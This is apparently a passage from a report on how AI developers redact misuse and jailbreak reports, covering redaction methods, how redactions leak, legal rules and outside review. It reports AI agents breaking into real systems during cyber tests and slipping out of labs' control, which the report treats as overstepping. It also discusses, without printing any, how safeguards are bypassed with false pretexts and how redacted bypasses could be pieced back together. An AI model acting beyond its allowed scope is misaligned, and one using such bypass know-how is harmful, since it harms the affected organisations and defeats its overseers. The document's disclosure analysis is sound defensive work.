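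It would have to do that anyway for developers outside the Forum. The list of members doesn't include the maker of Grok 4.5, in which FAR.AI found many universal jailbreaks, or the start-ups that sell modified open-weight models. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies, which might eventually include Grok's maker but probably not the start-ups.

### Showing governments the report first

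Anthropic made a broader promise to the US government on 30 June 2026, the day the export controls on Fable 5 ended. It agreed to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test the safeguards it builds in response, and give them its threat intelligence reports before publication. It also agreed to take part in a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, created under an executive order of 2 June.

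The promise doesn't include a notice period, and Anthropic doesn't specify whether officials will see more than the public text or whether they can ask for cuts. Officials who receive the indicators two weeks before publication can warn the victims, while receiving only the public text the evening before just lets them prepare for questions from the press. If officials can request cuts, they could catch a dangerous sentence, but they could also remove something that embarrasses their government, so the company should keep a record of each request and the reason for it. The promise also covers only one government, though the victims may live anywhere.

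Before this promise, the company's stated practice was looser. Anthropic writes on its threat intelligence page that it shares what it has learned with governments, partners and the public "when relevant", which leaves Anthropic to decide what is relevant. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee that many frontier developers already have voluntary channels to the government, including to its AI testing centre, but he gave no figures for how often they use them. The Forum itself was still exploring how to share with governments in May.

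Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allow companies to tell each other, and on when the public could obtain information that a company had volunteered to an agency. If a journalist or an attacker could obtain a working bypass through a records request, the company would be right to send the agency a level 3 account and offer to demonstrate the rest in person.

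The Forum's brief warns that companies will also share less if doing so exposes them to penalties, and it recommends that joining a sharing scheme should not by itself trigger a duty to report to a regulator. That is reasonable for near misses and early warnings, but in a serious case it could leave the regulator unaware of a failure that five competitors know about.

### Redaction methods and what they lose

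The public version needs the most cutting. The simplest method is to move a passage down one detail level. In the fraud case, "the model gave weight to a claimed profession that nobody had verified" would become "the group used a false professional pretext". This reliably removes the explanation of how the evasion worked, but other developers then have to guess what to test, and readers can't tell whether the company understood its own failure.

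Paraphrase removes the attacker's words but keeps the idea. It hides a bypass that depends on exact wording, but it does almost nothing to hide one that depends on a convincing story, because anyone who knows the story can retell it in their own words. Paraphrase can also introduce errors, which may be why Anthropic published two conflicting accounts of the GTG-1002 cover story.

A labelled reconstruction, like the simulated instruction file that Anthropic published in 2025, shows defenders what the material looked like without reproducing it. The label is essential because researchers might otherwise train a classifier on text that no attacker wrote. The company should test the reconstruction on the affected models before publishing it, because the person who writes it usually knows why the original worked and may produce something that works just as well.

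Some bypasses, like the universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found, combine simple techniques. In the public version, an author can name the techniques without giving their order, or name only some of them. The private version should include the full sequence, because a developer needs it to build a classifier that evaluates whole sessions.

Delaying publication keeps the text intact but makes it less timely. This works better for explanations, which stay useful for months, than for indicators, which may be worthless within days.

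Omitting names protects victims, suspects and vulnerable products, but it also keeps the customers of an unnamed company from protecting themselves. Replacing a name with a consistent label such as "Reseller A" preserves some of the information, because readers can see that the same supplier appears in three cases. However, they may also be able to identify the supplier by combining details from those cases.

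### How redactions fail

Images often contain details that were removed from the text. An author may remove a reseller's name from every paragraph and then include a screenshot with the reseller's web address in a browser tab. A black box over a line in a PDF may leave the words underneath, where anyone can copy them. Retyping the relevant part is safer than covering up the rest. It also helps to have someone who didn't write the report list every legible word in each image.

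Readers can also reconstruct a bypass by combining reports that each withhold part of it. Suppose two companies have investigated the same group, which uses a bypass with four parts. If one company withholds the first two parts and the other withholds the last two, anyone who reads both reports has all four. The same can happen with a single company's reports if it describes a technique in spring and prints an excerpt in autumn. The author should therefore read the draft alongside everything already public about the same group, and companies that have warned each other privately should agree on which parts they will all leave out.

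The name of a tool can lead readers to the method. "The group used an account-pooling tool" is a level 2 sentence. Adding the tool's name puts the reader one search away from level 5 if the tool's public page has installation instructions. Google's table of eleven tools for evading access restrictions had this problem. Before printing a name, the author should search for it and rate the sentence by what the first page of results contains. Other AI providers can still get the name privately.

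Language models can also fill in redacted text. Removing wording that a model can guess withholds it from defenders and barely slows attackers down. A model is much worse at guessing facts found only in the company's records, such as which reseller sold the accounts, which of several plausible pretexts worked, and how often, so removing those facts is most likely to be worth the loss to defenders.

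### Testing the draft on an outsider

The author is badly placed to judge what a draft reveals, because someone who already knows the withheld details can easily overestimate or underestimate how much a reader could work out. A more reliable test is to give the draft to people who never saw the case, along with a strong model and web access, and see what they can recover.

The test needs a comparison group, since some people would guess the bypass without the draft. Suppose five outsiders receive the draft and five receive only what was already public. Each has a day to write eight versions of the pretext, and the company tries them on an isolated copy of the model from before the fix. If 12 of the 40 versions written with the draft work, compared with 4 of the 40 written without it, the draft seems to have raised the success rate from 10% to 30%. With so few attempts, though, the true increase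 could be anywhere from about 3 to 37 percentage points. Even that range is too narrow, because eight attempts by the same person tend to resemble each other, so a test this small can reveal a bad leak but can't show that a draft is safe.

The outsiders should have at least one strong open-weight model, running on the company's own machines. A hosted model may refuse to help with the reconstruction, which would make the draft look safer than it is, because an attacker can use an open-weight model that doesn't refuse. Using a competitor's hosted model would also put the draft on the competitor's servers. The company should guard any working jailbreak the outsiders produce as carefully as the original.

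The outsiders should also try to identify the people described in the report. An author in San Francisco may think "a retired teacher in a northern port" is vague, but the teacher's neighbours may recognise who it is.

### Redacting a passage

The following paragraph might come from the company's internal file on the fraud group. All the details are invented, and even this example leaves out the pretext itself.

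> On 4 May, four days after our ban, the group bought 30 accounts from Lanternfish Cloud. The model refused to write to victims, but it wrote the message when a user claimed a profession in a new session. The claim worked in 30% of our tests, but never when we checked a professional registration number. The group wrote to 212 people from recovery-desk.example. One of them, Ruth Calder, a retired teacher in Hull, paid $1,900.

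Once the fix has held, the public version could read:

> In May, a fraud group that we had banned returned through resold accounts. Our model refused to write to victims until a user made a false claim about their profession. The claim never worked in tests where we checked a professional registration number. The group wrote to about 200 people from recovery-desk.example, and at least one of them lost money. We have withheld the reseller's name, the wording of the claim and how often it worked. Affected developers have this information.

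| Original detail | Change | Reason | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May, four days after the ban | "In May" | The exact dates show the group which purchase the company noticed | Other developers can't match the date to their own sign-ups |
| 30 accounts | Cut | If the group bought 50, it would learn that 20 survived | The size of the operation |
| Lanternfish Cloud | Cut | Readers could become customers | A name to search for, which developers get privately |
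| In a new session | Cut | It is part of the sequence | A hint that classifiers should look across sessions |
| 30% success rate | Cut | It tells attackers how many attempts to make | A measure of how badly the safeguard failed |
| Registration number check | Kept | It points to a remedy and doesn't help anyone without a valid number | Nothing |
| 212 people | "About 200" | The exact figure could show the group which mailing list the company has | Very little |
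| The domain | Kept | Victims can recognise it and banks can block it | Nothing |
| Ruth Calder, her job, town and payment | "At least one of them lost money" | Even without her name, the sum would tell the group who had talked | The scale of one person's loss |

The sentence about the registration check is the most useful one in the passage for other developers, but a cautious editor might cut it because it concerns the safeguard. The company can include the final two sentences without reducing safety, and readers learn from them what kind of information is missing.

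If the fix hadn't held, the company would publish at level 2. It would mention only "a false pretext" in the second sentence and cut the sentence on registration numbers, because that sentence reveals that the pretext involved a profession.

### What the law requires

Two American states and the European Union have rules on what AI developers can remove from safety documents. As of December 2026, none of these rules applies to an ordinary public misuse report.

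| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary |
| Permitted cuts | Those needed to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | The same | Those that keep safeguards effective or protect sensitive commercial information |
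| Duty to explain cuts | Yes | Yes | None stated for public summaries |
| Full copy | The developer keeps it for five years | The developer keeps it for five years | The EU's AI Office receives the full model report |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer that redacts a document to describe the "character and justification" of the redaction, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives the starting date as 1 January 2026. The rule covers only documents that the same section requires, chiefly the developer's safety framework and the transparency reports it publishes with new models. SB 53 does not require misuse reports, so a company can redact one heavily without saying so.

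New York's redaction rule, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is almost word for word the same. The state's official code, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), lists it as effective from January 2027. According to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, a stricter earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division see the unredacted safety protocol on request. The redaction clause that replaced it requires developers to keep the full text but doesn't give officials that right. With it, officials could have checked whether a company's cuts were justified.

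Both states have one rule that could apply to a misuse report. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements, wherever they appear, about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage it. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The fraud case falls far below that threshold. But if a company reported that its safeguards had stopped a biological weapons project, and left out that the model had first given expert help, that redaction could make the report misleading. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

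Developers must also report some misuse privately. California gives them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" and New York will give them 72 hours, with 24 hours in both states when someone is in imminent danger. For misuse, the definition mostly requires that a catastrophic harm has already happened, so a weapons project that the company caught in time would not usually qualify. The reports need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, so a level 1 account could be enough. Both states exempt these reports from public records requests.

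Under the European *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), private reports must contain much more detail. A report on a serious incident must analyse the root cause, including the inputs people used and any way they got around the safeguards. For a jailbreak, that could amount to a level 4 or 5 account. The developer sends a first report within days, an update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must keep its records for at least five years. A hacking campaign like GTG-1002 might be reportable as a serious cybersecurity breach. The fraud case would be reportable only if the authorities regarded the victims' losses as serious harm to property.

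Signing the code is voluntary, but it is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. According to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office can enforce the Act's rules for new general-purpose models from August 2026 and for older ones from August 2027. The code's rule on public summaries covers safety frameworks and model reports, so, like the American laws, it leaves public misuse reports up to the company.

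The state laws may not last in their present form. In June, GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported on a House draft that would suspend state laws on AI development and extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats. Congress wrote that act to address attacks on computer networks, so it is unclear how far it covers jailbreaks. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws.

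Older, more general laws may matter more. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI under state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, over the July incident in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI objects to being singled out over a problem it says every major lab has identified, and points to the detailed technical and independent reports it has published.

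No court has ruled on these claims, and they concern the behaviour of OpenAI's own agents, not misuse by customers. But the state is using the gap between what a company told officials and what it told the public as evidence of deception. A company that gives the authorities a full file and the public a short report creates the same kind of gap. It can defend the gap much more easily if it states in the public report that it has included only a selection of cases, how many it left out, and why.

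## How readers can check a redacted report

California says OpenAI left incidents out of its public reports, and people who read only those reports could not have known about them. Any misuse report that withholds details poses the same problem. Redaction can keep attackers from learning how to bypass safeguards, but it can also hide a weak investigation, an exaggerated threat or an embarrassing failure from customers and regulators.

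Companies have reasons to present their cases favourably. Forrester calls the reports marketing, because many businesses hesitate to buy AI products they don't trust. A provider can reassure them by showing that it detected and stopped an attack, then added protections against the next one. Attacks the provider never noticed can't appear in its reports, and those it handled badly appear only if it chooses to include them.

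The reports also support policy positions. In October 2026, Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's safety record against a critic in a public reply, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei cited the September misuse report as evidence that the company had seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. Anthropic had been more careful in the report itself and did not claim that the biologists intended harm.

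AI companies also face financial pressure. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes two companies that are preparing to sell shares to the public. They have to persuade investors that business is sound and assure governments that their models are not too dangerous. A report about a frightening attack that the company stopped suits both audiences.

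Forrester nevertheless thinks that security teams are too cynical about these reports. Only the AI providers can see how attackers use their models, so a team that dismisses the reports has no other source for much of this evidence. Security vendors, by comparison, usually reveal their own breaches only when someone forces them to. Forrester also considers it unfair to hold AI companies to the reporting standards of the best security vendors, as some critics of the GTG-1002 report did. (Forrester sells advice to security teams and invites clients to book sessions on the subject, so it has an interest too.)

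Companies sometimes publish information that hurts them. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had admitted running 133 million exchanges with contractors while its bioweapon classifiers were off. Mowshowitz, in a commentary also called *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), credits the company with voluntary and alarming disclosures, assuming it isn't silently leaving out the worst. Such an admission is good evidence about the failure it describes, but readers can't tell from it how many other failures there were.

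### Checks that don't require the bypass

A misuse report makes several claims that readers can check separately. In the fraud case, a bank can search its records for the published payment address, and a telecoms company can look for messages containing the domain. If they find matches, the scam was real and had victims, but they can't tell whether a model wrote the messages. Another AI developer might be able to tell if it finds accounts from the same reseller that were writing to the same people.

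Victims, too, can confirm only part of a report. An extorted organisation can confirm the theft, the date and the demand, but only the AI company has the conversations in which the attacker planned it. Confirmation is much stronger when the other party has its own records. On 4 August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope of its cyber tests in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside an independent report. Because the institute had run the tests and published first, Anthropic could not have understated the number of such runs without someone noticing.

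The company should also list what it removed and why, which state laws already require for some safety documents. The most useful item on the list is whether the report's conclusions depend on the missing material. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, addresses this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, except where the report notes it, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A company could write the same sentence about its own report, but it would carry less weight because the company would be vouching for its own cuts.

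### A reviewer who sees the full file

METR has done an outside review of another kind of redacted document, Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* on the dangers of its own models. In one part of the report, Anthropic argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the internal version of the report.

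The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This is roughly what a reader of a redacted misuse report needs. The public still doesn't have the examples, but it knows that the public version made the monitoring look better than it was. Anthropic may have had a good reason to remove them, since a description of what monitoring misses could help someone evade it. But the same cut can also improve the company's image, and readers need someone who has seen both versions to tell them which effects it had.

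Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers in this position can find what a company left out of the public version, but not what it left out of both. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR says it changed none of its own conclusions during Anthropic's check before publication.

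METR had better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic provided extensive internal data as well as the private report. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold for speeding up AI research. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. A company that hires a reviewer for a misuse report should accept at least those terms.

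Reviewers also find ordinary mistakes. In a review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed with that report's conclusion too, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, and would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Readers who see only a headline that an outside reviewer "agreed" with a company can therefore miss that the reviewer thought the company's evidence was poor.

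Even preparing for a review can make the record more complete. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems during cyber tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff collecting material for METR then found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

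But outside reviewers can work only with what the company gives them. In the investigation of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026).

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR's published criticisms are some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. But a reviewer that needs the company's permission to return has a reason to soften or withhold criticism, and readers can't see what it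 withheld.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that society can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which nobody has a settled way to measure. Misuse reports are easier to check because most of their claims are about past events that left records. Someone with access to the fraud file can count the accounts, read the refusals and check the date of the ban without resolving any scientific dispute.

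A reviewer can also check how the company selected its cases, which is very hard to do from outside. Suppose the company closed 200 cases in a year, 20 of which involved serious failures, and published 12. If the company chooses which files the reviewer sees, it can leave out all 20 serious failures. If the reviewer draws 20 files at random, the chance of missing every serious failure is about 11%.

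### The December 2026 cryptography findings

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced a discovery but withheld nearly everything about it. The first news came on 2 December, when three US government agencies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, and that there was no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

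The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He confirmed that the discovery concerned algorithms currently in use and was separate from a theoretical attack on newer cryptography that Anthropic had published that Monday. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. He declined to name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer, and he referred questions about who made the discovery to the NSA.

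On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) identified themselves in a joint statement. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The companies did not name any algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

The British confirmation makes it much less likely that the companies invented or misunderstood the finding. But it isn't fully independent, because the agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Martin doesn't explain how the agency checked the mathematics. The confirmation also doesn't cover the companies' account of their own conduct. Outsiders can't check that the companies reported the weaknesses "promptly" without knowing when they found them.

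Saying so little caused problems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. Bitcoin depends on a type of mathematics called elliptic curves, and its owners could not tell from the statement whether that type was affected. But the companies did say that the American post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, were safe. Organisations can start moving to those standards without knowing which of the older algorithms is weak. Similarly, a misuse report can sometimes describe a remedy, such as checking a professional registration number, without describing the evasion method it blocks.

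Anthropic had been far more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) explains that outsiders can easily check a full attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys and signs messages of their choice. That attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. Subtler improvements, like the one on AES, take expert work to verify.

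A company could give a similar demonstration without sharing the code if it forged a signature on a message chosen by an outsider. A public demonstration would reveal which algorithm was weak, but the company could show it privately to a few trusted cryptographers. The same method would work for a bypass. A reviewer would pick a request that the model refuses, the company would add the pretext without showing it to the reviewer, and the reviewer would see whether the model then complies. This would show whether the pretext works, but the reviewer would need the attacker's conversations to confirm that the fraud group used it.

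### Hash commitments

A company that can't release a file yet can use a hash function to make it possible to prove later that the file existed today. A hash function is a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters, which acts as a fingerprint. The same file always produces the same fingerprint. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to recover the file from its fingerprint or to create a different file with the same fingerprint.

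Even a tiny change produces a completely different result. With a common hash function called SHA-256, the fingerprint has 64 characters, of which these are the first 16:

| Text | Start of the fingerprint |
|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | d7a8fbb307d78094 |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog. | ef537f25c895bfa7 |

The only difference is the full stop. The company in the fraud case could use the method as follows:

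1. Its investigators write the full account of the pretext and add a long string of random characters at the end.
2. They compute the fingerprint of the whole file.
3. The company prints the fingerprint in its public report and keeps the file secret.
4. When other developers have fixed their models, it releases the file, including the random characters.
5. Any reader can compute the fingerprint of the released file and compare it with the printed one.

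The random characters prevent guessing. If the file contained only the sentence "The reseller was Lanternfish Cloud", someone with a list of a thousand resellers could put each name into the sentence, compute the fingerprints and see which one matched. The wording of a pretext may be short enough to guess in the same way.

Anthropic used hash commitments in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found large numbers of software flaws. More than 99% of the flaws had no patch at the time, so the company kept the details secret, published commitments to them, and promised to release them after the flaws were patched, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. In *The Zero-Day Machine*, an investor's analysis, Stanley counts the commitments and the already patched flaws as partial validation, but writes that the full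 scale of the claims still rests on Anthropic's credibility.

Someone who doubted in April that Mythos Preview was unusually capable could learn nothing from a list of fingerprints. The UK's AI Security Institute provided better evidence by testing the model itself. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that the model was a step up from earlier frontier models, particularly in simulated attacks with many steps.

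When the company releases the file, a matching fingerprint proves that the file existed in exactly that form by the date the fingerprint appeared, so the company can't have rewritten its account later to fit how events turned out. A match doesn't prove that the account is accurate. If the investigators blamed the wrong group in May, a file containing that mistake would still match the fingerprint published in May.

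A company can also abuse the method by committing to several conflicting accounts and later releasing only the one that proved correct. To prevent this, it should number its commitments and describe in general terms what each one covers, so that readers can ask about any it never opens. It could still refuse to open one, or keep postponing the release because some model remains vulnerable. Leaving a copy with an outside reviewer, along with a date or condition for release, makes both harder.

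The joint cryptography statement contains no fingerprint. If each company had published one when it made its discovery, even without describing the discovery, it could later prove that it had the result by then. A fingerprint published now could show only what the companies knew in December.

The fraud company should split its misuse file into parts before computing any fingerprints, because removing even one name afterwards changes the result. If it publishes a single fingerprint for the whole file, it can never let readers check the file against it without exposing Ruth Calder and the other victims. The parts could include the timeline, the test results, the wording of the pretext and the victims' details, and each should have a separate fingerprint made with its own random characters. The company can then release the timeline in a few months and the wording after the last fix, and never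 release the victims' details.
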